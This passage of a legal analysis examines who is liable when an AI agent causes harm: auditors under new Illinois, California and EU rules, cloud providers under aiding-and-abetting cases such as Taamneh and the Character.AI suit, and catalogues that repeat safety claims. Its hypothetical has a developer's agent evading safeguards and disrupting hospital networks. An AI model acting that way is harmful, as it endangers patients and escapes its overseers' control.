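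Removal from the register is a serious threat to a firm that depends on covered audits, but it cannot deter someone who never registered. AB 1405 itself sets no fine for either. Public prosecutors could probably seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under California's general Unfair Competition Law, under which breaking another statute can count as an unlawful business practice. Private claimants would gain less from that law, because they must have lost money or property and can generally recover only money that the defendant obtained from them. D paid E for the audit, so a clinic that bought D's agent would have nothing to recover from E.

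### California's optional tier

SB 813, signed on the same day, lets auditors seek a higher status, that of *independent verification organization* (IVO), which the state gives to auditors it designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. Those procedures must take account of conflicts of interest, poor records and material misrepresentations in audit reports. An IVO that lies could lose its status, but SB 813 sets no fine either.

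Developers don't have to use independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their main legal reason to hire one is a rule in the enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the rule's exact meaning is unclear, but an audit may give a company some protection.

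That protection is probably modest. D could tell the jury about its audit, but a judge might well have allowed that without the rule. The patients could reply that the audit was superficial, or that D ignored what it found. An earlier version of the bill would have protected certified developers much more strongly. The rule applies to suits over a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI. That wording covers a suit against D, and perhaps one against a hospital that used the agent, but it doesn't fit a suit against E for careless auditing very well.

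Newsom has since told the agency to move faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires it to publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027 and to complete key work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Mondaq's summary gives the registry deadline as May 1 in one place and December 1 in another. An early registry would let auditors sign up sooner, but registration still won't be compulsory until 2029.

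Other states are being more cautious. Connecticut has opted for a pilot programme for IVOs, and Virginia for a study.

### Auditing without agreed standards

The wording of the new laws partly supports TechNet's objection about missing standards. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants use that phrase for the rules on auditing financial statements, which don't specify how hard an auditor should try to break a model's safeguards. California requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

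The Illinois bill's House sponsor thought existing firms could do the audits, and has a point about much of the work. An accounting firm can check whether D held the safety review that its framework promised. Judging whether the review was any good takes people who understand frontier models, so the act requires the auditor to have experience of employing or hiring them. The industry also wasn't united behind the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

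California's SB 813 requires the agency to find suitable standards. It must consider what standards bodies, auditors and AI companies have already published, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Until the agency finishes, an auditor accused of carelessness can still argue that it had no guidance on what a careful audit involved.

### Europe requires some certifiers to carry insurance

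The EU's AI Act is stricter with some certifiers, called notified bodies, which assess certain "high-risk" AI systems before they go on sale. The rules on medical devices use notified bodies too. A notified body must carry appropriate liability insurance for this work unless its government assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. The act doesn't set a minimum amount of insurance. None of the Illinois and California laws requires an AI auditor to carry any. A notified body that breaches its main duties under the act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

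The insurance duty doesn't apply to evaluators of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce any "systemic" risks, but they don't need a notified body's approval. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to using independent outside evaluators in many cases, but the code doesn't bind the evaluators. Even most high-risk systems need only an internal check by the company that makes them. So E would need this insurance only if it became a notified body, for instance to assess certain biometric systems.

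### Can injured people rely on a breach?

| Law | Duties on the developer | Duties on the assurer | What the assurer risks from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | No deceptive or unfair practices | The same, if it operates for profit | An order, then penalties for breaking it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit, compliance with its framework, no false safety statements | Competence, independence, accepted auditing standards | No penalty under the act |
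| California AB 1405 | None | Registration, independence, full reports, ten-year records | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
| California SB 813 | None | Only for auditors that become IVOs | Loss of IVO status |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment before sale, sometimes by a notified body | Competence, independence and insurance for notified bodies | Fines and loss of notified status |
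| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Risk duties, including testing for the most capable models | No equivalent duties | No equivalent fine |

None of the American audit laws in the table expressly lets a patient sue E for breaking it. But a patient who sues for ordinary negligence may be able to use the breach as evidence that E was careless. In Illinois, breaking a law meant to protect life or property is evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. California law goes a little further and presumes carelessness if the breach injured a person or property and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury and to protect a group that included the victim.

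No court has applied either rule to an AI audit. Because the Illinois act preserves existing rights, its clause denying victims a new right to sue shouldn't by itself stop them from using a breach as evidence. The act is also plainly meant to protect life, since it deals with catastrophic risks. E would argue that the legislature deliberately left auditors out of the penalty clause, and that an agent's mistake in one clinic isn't the kind of harm the act was meant to prevent. The second argument would be strong if the case involved a small accident, but weak if it involved an attack on a whole hospital network.

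Which duty E broke also matters. Assigning people who didn't understand the system could easily explain why they missed the flaw, but a failure to register explains much less. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no medical licence, and New York's highest court held that the missing licence didn't show that the treatment was careless. (The state's legislature later changed that rule for unlicensed medical practice.) California's SB 813 doesn't create liability solely because someone failed to meet one of its standards, so the patients would also need other evidence of carelessness there.

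These rules would do little for customers who lost only money. California's presumption covers only injuries to people and property, and breaking an audit law wouldn't by itself give E a duty to everyone who relied on its report. The clinics would still have to satisfy section 552 or New York's near-privity test.

The record-keeping rules could be more useful to claimants than the new duties. A registered California auditor must keep its reports, and the documents that support its results, for at least ten years. The patients' lawyers could ask a court to order E to hand over its files, which might show fewer attempts to break the safeguards than its report claimed. Illinois exempts any audit papers held by the state from public records requests, but that doesn't stop a court from ordering an auditor to produce its own. The bigger problem in Illinois is that D may have stopped the auditor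 from taking notes or copies, in which case much of the evidence would be in D's files.

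## When does supplying computing power make a cloud provider liable?

The new audit laws regulate developers and auditors, and none of them covers a company that only supplies the machines. A hospital or patient who wants money from cloud company C for powering D's agent has to rely on older law, and the usual claim is aiding and abetting. (C also resells the agent and repeats D's safety claim, which the next section deals with.)

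Most American states follow section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* in some form. The claimant must prove that the developer committed a wrong, that the cloud provider knew about it, and that the cloud provider gave the developer substantial help. *Central Bank* bars investors from bringing this claim under Rule 10b-5, but customers and patients can bring it under state law.

### The burglar's bookkeeper

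The leading American case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in, and Halberstam's estate sued Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for five years. Welch had no job. He went out most evenings and came home with antiques, jewellery and precious metals. He melted some of this into bars in the garage. Hamilton kept his books, which recorded money from customers but no payments to suppliers. She also had customers make their checks out to her.

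The federal appeals court in Washington held Hamilton liable for Halberstam's death because she had knowingly helped with the burglaries, and violence is a foreseeable risk of burglary. She wasn't there when he died, and nobody alleged that she knew about the killing.

The court used six factors to decide whether her help was substantial:

- the nature of the wrong;
- the amount of help;
- whether the helper was present;
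- the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer;
- the helper's state of mind;
- how long the help lasted.

Extending liability from the burglary to the killing could matter for D's patients. If C knowingly helped D deceive hospitals about the agent's safeguards, C might also have to pay for injuries that foreseeably followed, even though it never wanted anyone to get hurt.

### A service open to everyone

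Forty years later the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) applied the same test in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. A gunman acting for ISIS had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal law that makes people liable for aiding terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, failed to remove many of its accounts, and recommended its videos to users.

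The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Thomas accepted that, on the facts alleged, the companies knew they were playing some sort of role in ISIS's activities. But they let ISIS post videos like everyone else, and their recommendation software handled its videos like any others. He described their relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, also attributes the result mainly to Twitter offering an off-the-shelf service.

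Thomas compared the platforms to phone companies, which don't aid a drug deal merely because the dealers arrange it by phone. He also found no general duty on such companies to cut off customers who they discover are using the service for crime. (Some reformers want to make cloud companies check who their customers are.)

Under this test, the less a defendant helped, the more evidence a claimant needs that it meant to help. A court can more easily infer a guilty mind when the help was direct or extraordinary. Thomas left room for claims against a company that provides a routine service in an unusual way or supplies something especially dangerous. His example was a 1943 case in which a drug distributor mailed a doctor far more morphine than normal. The claimant must also make clear how much the defendant helped. The family alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS but didn't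 say how much, and Thomas observed that it might have been $50.

C is in a worse position than Twitter in one respect, because C's help was much closer to the harm. C's machines were running D's agent when it disrupted the hospitals, whereas no one alleged that the gunman had used the platforms at all. But D is a lawful business with a useful product, so C has far less reason than Hamilton had to suspect that anything is wrong.

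*Taamneh* also doesn't bind a state court applying its own state's tort law, because the Supreme Court was interpreting a federal statute. Justice Jackson warned in a separate opinion that the principles the Court had drawn from general tort law might not carry over to other contexts. Even in terrorism cases, lower courts disagree about whether a claimant must allege that the defendant intended to help, according to the law firm Freshfields.

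### Google and Character.AI

The first important ruling on a cloud company's liability for an AI product came in May 2025, in a suit brought by Megan Garcia. Her son Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, when he was 14. He grew attached to one of the chatbots and killed himself ten months later. Garcia sued Character Technologies, the startup that made the app, along with its two founders and Google.

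Google had unusually close ties to the startup Character.AI. Its founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model, and in 2021 they asked to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the startup with cloud services, including specialised chips, in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal to license the startup's model, and rehired the founders.

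In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused Google's request to dismiss the claims against it. At that stage she had to assume that all of Garcia's allegations were true, so she decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue.

Conway required the helper to actually know about the wrong, and carelessness or even recklessness in failing to find out wasn't enough. Florida's federal courts have worked out the difference mostly in cases about banks. A bank that overlooks odd transactions on a fraudster's account doesn't have actual knowledge. But in *Perlman v. Wells Fargo* (2014), a claim survived because the bank's fraud investigator had examined the accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on.

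Google's internal research served the same purpose here as the bank's investigation. Garcia alleged that Google's reports had revealed LaMDA's defects, that its employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and that the startup had built Character.AI on that model. Conway reasoned that if all this was true, a jury could infer that Google knew the startup was distributing a defective product.

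Google objected that nobody can aid and abet a product liability wrong, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without knowing about it. Conway replied that the claimant can still prove the *helper* knew.

Conway distinguished *Taamneh* on the question of assistance. Twitter's services were open to the public and the same for everyone, but Google's were available only to highly sophisticated customers and, according to Garcia, fitted to Character.AI's specific needs. Garcia also alleged that without Google's chips Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Conway gave weight to how much Google had helped, for how long, and how close the two companies were.

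### Is computing power a component?

Conway let a second claim continue, which treats Google as the manufacturer of a component part. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part can be liable for the finished product if the part was itself defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

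Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI. Conway said it would not have been enough if the startup had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But she thought the allegations went further, and she treated the cloud services as evidence that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, but that did not amount to substantial participation in integrating the seats into the cars.

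This is the least convincing part of her decision. Character.AI also wouldn't have been a product without electricity, but nobody would say the power company helped design it. The component claim makes more sense if Google supplied the underlying model, but in that case the chips add little to the claim.

If other courts follow Conway on this point, the ruling could affect cloud companies more than the aiding claim, because a claimant who proves a product defect doesn't have to show that the supplier knew about it or that anyone made a false safety statement. C's best protection would be to show that it supplied machines but didn't help design the agent.

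### What the critics said

Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported Google's request for an immediate appeal. They argued that the "customisation" apparently consisted of the startup selecting and configuring tools from Google's public range, as any business customer does. If that counts as substantial assistance, they said, almost every company that provides hosting, payments or messaging could be sued over what its customers do.

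The groups are right that a setting the customer chooses from a menu is weak evidence of the supplier's involvement. But they overstated the danger when they warned that companies could face suits "based solely on how a third party uses their tools". Conway also required actual knowledge, which a payments company that has never studied its customer's chatbot doesn't have. Few suppliers once employed their customer's founders and refused, on safety grounds, to release the product those founders had developed.

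In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who blogs about internet law, attacked the finding on Google's knowledge. Google's concerns dated from 2021, and Conway could not yet consider what Google or the startup had done about them since. If Google thought the startup had fixed the problem, it didn't know that the app was defective. This seems right, and would have been a strong argument once both sides had produced their evidence. The claim needed proof about the app Sewell used, and concerns about an earlier model provide only part of that proof.

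Goldman, who says he isn't an expert on product liability, also feared that the component ruling could make any company that lets others build on its language model strictly liable for whatever they build. That reading is too broad, because a claimant would still have to prove either that the model itself was defective or that the company substantially participated in integrating it.

The companies reportedly agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury decided what Google had known. No appeals court appears to have reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it. The ruling probably influences settlement talks more than the law, because a claimant whose claim survives a motion to dismiss can usually obtain the defendant's internal documents.

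### The billion-dollar copyright case

Cloud companies gained a new argument on March 25, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years it received 163,148 notices that people were using particular connections to share copyrighted music. According to the music companies that sued, it cut off 32 subscribers for this and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

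The Supreme Court overturned the finding that Cox was liable. Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use the service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for instance by advertising its service as a tool for piracy, or that the service was tailored to infringement. Knowing that some customers will infringe, and doing too little to stop them, isn't enough.

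Under *Cox*, a service is "tailored" to infringement only if it has no substantial lawful use. When Conway said that Google's services suited the startup's particular needs, she meant ordinary technical customisation. A cluster of machines that C designs for D would be customised in her sense, but it would not be tailored under *Cox* because it obviously has lawful uses. If the *Cox* rule applied to ordinary tort claims, C would almost always win unless it had encouraged D to deceive people.

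The ruling probably doesn't apply to them directly. Thomas reasoned that the Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and said the Court was "loath to expand such liability" beyond its earlier copyright decisions. That reason has little force in state tort law, where judges created aiding-and-abetting liability and can change it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the ruling will help AI companies too, but that prediction concerns suits by copyright owners over what users do with AI tools.

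Justice Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had no good reason to recognise only two routes to liability. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted the infringers under the general law. Her opinion is more useful than the majority's to claimants suing a cloud company, because she explains how far knowledge can stand in for intent. In her example, someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. A court can treat the giver as having intended to help, even if they didn't want anyone shot.

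However, the knowledge has to be quite specific. Sotomayor pointed to *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico had sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The makers surely knew that some dealers were selling guns illegally, but Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that they knew which ones. Cox could similarly tell from a notice which connection someone had used, but not whether the culprit was the subscriber, a teenager in the house or a neighbour with the password.

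C, by contrast, knows exactly who D is, and its engineers may know the agent well. But under Sotomayor's approach, C would still be liable only if it was practically certain that D was committing a wrong, and she spoke for only two justices. The Supreme Court has refused three times in four years to hold a supplier liable for what its customers did. State judges don't have to follow those decisions, but they are likely to notice them.

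English law is at least as hard on claimants. In *CBS Songs v. Amstrad* (1988), record companies sued Amstrad for selling twin-deck machines that made it easy to copy cassettes. Amstrad must have known that many buyers would copy music illegally, but the House of Lords ruled in its favour because the buyers alone decided what to copy. In England, someone who helps with a wrong is normally liable only if they share a plan with the wrongdoer to commit it. A hospital suing C in London would therefore need evidence that C and D had planned the misleading sales campaign together.

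### The two suits against Microsoft

Plaintiffs in two California cases have brought similar claims against Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing cloud supplier and investor, but neither case has produced a decision on whether Microsoft was liable.

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charitable purpose of his donations, and accused Microsoft of helping them. In January 2026 the judge ruled that a jury should decide whether Microsoft had known about the alleged wrong. The trial ended in May with a verdict that Musk had sued too late, so the jury never decided what Microsoft knew. The case shows that an aiding claim against a cloud company can reach trial, but the alleged wrong did not involve safety claims.

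The other suit, which is much more relevant, arose from a murder-suicide in Connecticut. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home and then killed himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The bank serving as Adams's executor sued in San Francisco, naming OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and unidentified employees and investors as defendants, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025).

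The suit alleges that Microsoft did more than supply computing power. According to Fortune (2025), it claims that Microsoft approved a riskier ChatGPT model in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety tests short. It also alleges that Microsoft "endorsed and helped bring to market" the model. Insurance Journal (2025) noted that the system card for that model, GPT-4o, thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment".

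The acknowledgement is decent evidence that Microsoft helped prepare the release, but it does little to show that Microsoft knew about a flaw, since a safety team that had found one might just as easily have got it fixed. The allegation about shortened testing would help the estate much more if internal messages supported it.

No court appears to have ruled on Microsoft's role. A California state court has combined the case with a dozen others against OpenAI, according to Legal Newsline. The ruling reported in April 2026 came in a separate federal suit brought for Soelberg's own estate, and it only allowed that suit to go ahead alongside the state case.

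### Knowing about a danger and knowing about a lie

In Conway, the question was whether Google knew that the app was defective, because Google had allegedly helped to distribute a defective product. A claimant who says that C helped D make a false safety statement must instead prove that C knew what D was telling people and knew that it was untrue.

Suppose C's security staff find a way around the agent's safeguards. C now knows that the agent is dangerous. But if D's sales page says that the safeguards sometimes fail, D hasn't deceived anyone about that, so C has no fraud to help with. C also might not know what D has told hospitals, particularly if D told them in a private sales meeting.

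Conversely, a manager at C might learn that E tested only an earlier version of the agent, without knowing whether the current one is safe. The manager would then know that D's claim about E is misleading. If hospitals relied on the claim, C's knowledge could support a suit for aiding fraud, even though nobody at C had found a flaw in the agent.

Everyone in the industry knows that advanced models are risky, and developers say so in their own prospectuses. If that knowledge were enough, every large cloud company would be aiding every developer it served. The Adams case alleges more specific knowledge, that OpenAI had cut its testing short. A cloud provider could know this without knowing that the model was defective, and it would prove knowledge of a false statement only if OpenAI had told the public that the testing was complete.

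If C's engineers know that D's claim is false but D's own staff sincerely believe it, D hasn't committed fraud, so the hospitals would have to argue that C aided D's *negligent* misrepresentation. Courts disagree about whether anyone can aid and abet negligence. Conway's answer to Google suggests that she might allow it, since she saw no problem with a helper knowing more than the law requires the main wrongdoer to know.

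### Three versions of cloud company C

If an AI developer lied to hospitals about its safeguards and a cloud provider only supplied the computing power, the provider's liability depends on how closely it worked with the developer, what it knew, and which court's approach the judge prefers.

| Approach | C rents D standard machines | C builds D a custom cluster and invests in it | C does the same and keeps helping after its staff learn of the lie |
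|---|---|---|---|
| *Taamneh* | C wins | C probably wins, because nothing suggests it meant to help with a lie | Uncertain; new help for the sales campaign would hurt C most |
| *Garcia* | C wins | Enough help, but C wins unless it knew of the lie | The claim probably goes to trial |
| *Cox* majority, if a court extended it to tort | C wins | C wins | C wins unless it encouraged the lie |
| Sotomayor in *Cox* | C wins | C probably wins | C could lose if it was practically certain that hospitals were being deceived |

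C's case is easiest if D rented standard machines on the same terms as thousands of other customers. A news report that the agent had misbehaved would be at most a red flag, and C would have no general duty to investigate or to cut D off.

A custom cluster and an investment make C look more like Google in *Garcia*. The help is large, lasts for years and fits D's particular needs, and C profits if the agent sells. But a financial motive to ignore a lie doesn't prove that C knew about it. The hospitals would need something like Google's internal reports, covering both D's statement and the model's flaws. The patients might find it easier to prove a different claim, that C knowingly helped D release a defective agent, because they would need to show only that C knew about the defect.

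In the third version, C's engineers discover in March that the safeguards don't work and that D is still telling hospitals they do. An employee's knowledge usually counts as the company's if it concerns that employee's job, so C couldn't easily claim ignorance even if the engineers never told their bosses. Some courts also treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, so C would be unwise to tell the engineers to stop looking.

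C's best remaining argument is that it helped run the agent but didn't help tell the lie. A judge who follows *Taamneh* closely might accept this, because the defendant must have helped with the particular wrong. The hospitals would answer that D committed fraud by selling them an agent under false pretences, and could not have delivered it without C's machines. Hamilton, who turned the stolen goods into money, was held liable even though she didn't take part in the break-ins.

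C's conduct after March could decide the case. If it only leaves the existing machines running, it can argue that it was passive and that switching off an agent in use at a hospital might have endangered patients. If it adds machines in April so that D can sign up 50 more hospitals, it is giving new help with full knowledge. The dates also limit who can claim. A hospital that bought the agent in February can't say that C knowingly helped D deceive it into buying, although a patient injured there in May might argue that C knowingly helped keep the deception going.

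C therefore has good reason to act as soon as its staff learn the truth. It could press D to correct the claim, refuse to add capacity until D does, and warn the hospitals if its contract with D allows it. Those steps would also make it much harder for a jury to believe that C wanted the lie to succeed.

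## When is a cloud company liable for a model it sells or a safety claim it repeats?

C also sells D's agent to hospitals through its online catalogue, where it repeats D's claim about the outside evaluator. Hospitals and patients may be able to sue C for selling the agent or for repeating the claim, and they wouldn't always have to prove that C knew the truth.

### What the catalogues promise

Bedrock, the model catalogue of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has different terms for different models. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Anthropic's models. A customer who uses one accepts a licence from Anthropic rather than Amazon. Anthropic supplies the models "as is" and limits its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. It promises to defend customers only against intellectual-property claims.

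Amazon itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock but classes them as "Third-Party Content". Amazon gives no warranties about such content under AWS's customer agreement. Customers must also cover Amazon's losses if outsiders sue over their use of the service.

Microsoft's catalogue, Foundry, offers more than 1,900 models in two groups. Microsoft sells one group under its own terms and tells customers that it "has evaluated these models". Most models in the other group, including Anthropic's, come from partners who typically validate the models themselves and supply the model cards that describe them. Microsoft describes most of the partners as "trusted", but in its general terms, *For Online Services*, it "assumes no responsibility or liability whatsoever" for products it doesn't sell as its own, even if the charge appears on a Microsoft bill.

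A hospital accepts terms like these when it signs up, but its patients don't. The terms also don't settle whether a cloud company is legally a seller, because a court can look at what the company actually does.

C could write a *quoting* listing for D's agent, such as "D reports that an outside evaluator confirmed the safeguards", or a *verifying* listing, such as "C has verified the safeguards". The choice of wording affects some claims far more than others.

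### Is the agent a product, and does C sell it?

In most American states, a business that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if the business wasn't careless. Under that rule, D's patients wouldn't have to show what C knew or how well it checked the agent. They would have to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective, and that C sold it. (Clinics that lost only bookings can't use this rule, because it doesn't cover pure economic loss.)

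American courts have traditionally reserved product liability for physical objects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters who had relied on an encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book wasn't a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one.

Courts have since moved in that direction. Henson's 2026 law review article, *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, describes how they used to resist calling algorithms products but now let more of these cases proceed. In the Character.AI case, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025), the judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where the complaint was about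 ideas the chatbot expressed. D's patients have an easier case on this point because they object to an agent's tampering with a network, not to anything it said. C would reply that it sells access to a service, and service providers are usually liable only if they were careless.

Whether C is a seller could depend on the state. Courts have disagreed on a similar question about goods that other businesses sell on Amazon. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery exploded and badly burned a woman who had bought it from a Hong Kong company. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had stored the battery, taken the payment, shipped the package and controlled the buyer's dealings with the seller. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. The Texas Supreme Court ruled that a company that never held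 title to a product wasn't its seller, even if it stored and shipped the product.

No court appears to have applied either case to a model catalogue. C closely resembles Amazon in *Bolger* because it runs the agent on its own machines, bills the hospital and can cut off access. In California, a line in the terms naming D as the seller probably wouldn't protect C. In Texas, C might not need that line, because C never owned the agent.

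Many states also protect sellers that didn't make the product, but often with exceptions. Texas makes an exception if the manufacturer is insolvent, and another if the seller made a false factual statement about the product, the claimant relied on it, and the claimant wouldn't have been hurt as badly had the statement been true. The verifying listing could trigger the second exception, though a patient who never saw the listing would struggle to prove reliance.

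A seller loses this protection more completely if it sells someone else's product as its own. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a later summary of American law by the body that wrote the *Restatement (Second)*, such a seller is liable as though it were the manufacturer. Microsoft's Copilot assistant is an obvious candidate for this rule, since Microsoft built it largely on OpenAI's models and sells it under its own name. If C renamed D's agent "C Ward Assistant", the agent would be a candidate too. Neither of the two listings presents the agent as C's own. Even the verifying listing presents C only as having checked the agent, and a buyer would still know that D made it.

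### When the claim becomes C's own

A seller usually doesn't make a manufacturer's claim its own by repeating it accurately and making clear whose claim it is. In *Baxter v. Ford* (1932), a driver bought a car after reading Ford's printed assurance that its windscreens were shatterproof. A pebble broke the glass and he lost an eye. The Washington Supreme Court gave him a new trial against Ford, which had published the assurance, but not against the dealer that sold him the car.

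The listing that quotes D puts C in roughly the dealer's position. C would lose that advantage if it dropped the words "D reports that", because "an outside evaluator confirmed the safeguards" would then be C's statement too. Attribution doesn't excuse a quotation that C knows is misleading. If C's staff know that E tested only an earlier version, a hospital could argue that C committed fraud by using the quote to sell the current one.

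The listing that says C verified the safeguards is much riskier. Like TRUSTe's promise of annual checks, it is false if C ran no tests, even if the safeguards work. If C tested carelessly and the safeguards don't work, the hospital has a good claim for negligent misrepresentation. C can't rely on the rules that protect E from claims by unknown readers, because C deals directly with the hospital and knows what the hospital is buying.

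Injured patients could compare C's claim with the *Good Housekeeping* seal, which the publisher had to award with ordinary care. Some states also follow section 402B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a seller that publicly misstates an important fact about a product can be liable for a consumer's physical injury even if it made an honest mistake. The buyer's reliance on the statement can be enough, even if the injured person never saw it. A patient would still have to persuade the court that they are a "consumer" of software their hospital bought, and that a rule written for physical goods covers software.

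Real catalogues tend to be worded more carefully than the verifying listing. When Microsoft tells customers that it has evaluated a model, it makes a factual claim about its own work but doesn't state what it found. If Microsoft did run an evaluation, a hospital would have trouble proving that claim false. The hospital could argue that customers assume the model passed, and that argument would be strong if the evaluation had found a serious flaw and Microsoft hadn't disclosed it.

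C's contract may limit what a hospital can recover. AWS's agreement, for instance, replaces earlier statements about its subject and normally caps liability at 12 months' fees for the service involved. American courts often enforce such terms between businesses when the seller was careless, but they are much less willing to do so when the seller lied. The terms don't bind patients who never agreed to them.

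### Does section 230 protect C?

In the United States, C can also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Congress had message boards in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover a catalogue that displays a developer's description of its model.

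Courts have read the protection broadly. Henson lists decisions from nine federal appeals courts that applied it. In one of them, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the company kept its immunity even though it had received repeated complaints about false posts. C could therefore argue that it isn't liable for a description D wrote and uploaded, even after C learned it was false. The argument is weaker if C's own sales staff chose the quotation and sent it to hospitals, and it fails if they changed D's words in a way that made them false.

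Section 230 doesn't cover C's own statements. In *Mazur v. eBay* (2008), buyers complained of fake bidding in auctions that eBay had advertised as safe. A federal court in California refused to give eBay immunity for that assurance because the words were eBay's own. A statement by C that it has verified the safeguards is the same kind of assurance.

Endorsing someone else's statement falls between these cases. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), a gossip site's operator selected defamatory posts about a teacher and added his own comments. The appeals court held that endorsing the posts didn't make him responsible for them, although section 230 wouldn't have protected defamatory comments of his own. So if C writes "we're impressed by D's safety record" under D's description, it probably doesn't become liable for errors in the description. It would be liable only for its own sentence, which is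 too vague to claim much.

One appeals court took a narrower view of the immunity in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had allegedly promoted to her. The court treated the algorithm's recommendations as TikTok's own speech, which section 230 doesn't protect. Henson acknowledges that other appeals courts have ruled differently. If more courts follow *Anderson*, C could lose its immunity when its catalogue recommends D's agent to a hospital.

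Section 230 immunity also gives C little protection against a claim that it sold a defective product. *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019) concerned a headlamp bought on Amazon that caught fire and burned down a house in Maryland. The appeals court held that section 230 didn't apply because the claim was about a sale, not a publication. Amazon still won, because the court found that it wasn't the seller under Maryland law.

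### The new European rules

European patients will soon have a clearer claim under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes certain businesses liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update to D's agent could bring it under the new law.

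The directive settles the American argument over software. Software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and an AI developer is its manufacturer. Information isn't a product, which probably excludes E's report. A patient can claim against:

- the manufacturer, including a company that puts its own name or trademark on the product and so presents itself as the manufacturer;
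- the maker of a defective component that caused the product to be defective, if the component was added within the manufacturer's control;
- anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it;
- if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative, or a company that handles warehousing and dispatch if there is neither;
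- a distributor, but only if no liable business in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

C would most likely be a distributor, and could then avoid liability by promptly naming D's European subsidiary. Amazon could easily do this for Anthropic's models, because Anthropic's Bedrock licence names an Irish company as the contracting party for customers in the European Economic Area. But if D had no European business and C was the first to offer the agent in Europe, C could be the importer and share D's liability from the start.

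C would be most exposed to liability if it put its brand on the agent. In *Fennia v. Philips* (2022), a coffee machine made by a Saeco company caused a fire. The machine carried both the Philips and Saeco names. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that Philips could be liable as a producer because it had allowed its name on the machine. Selling the agent as "C Ward Assistant, powered by D" would probably make C a manufacturer for the same reason.

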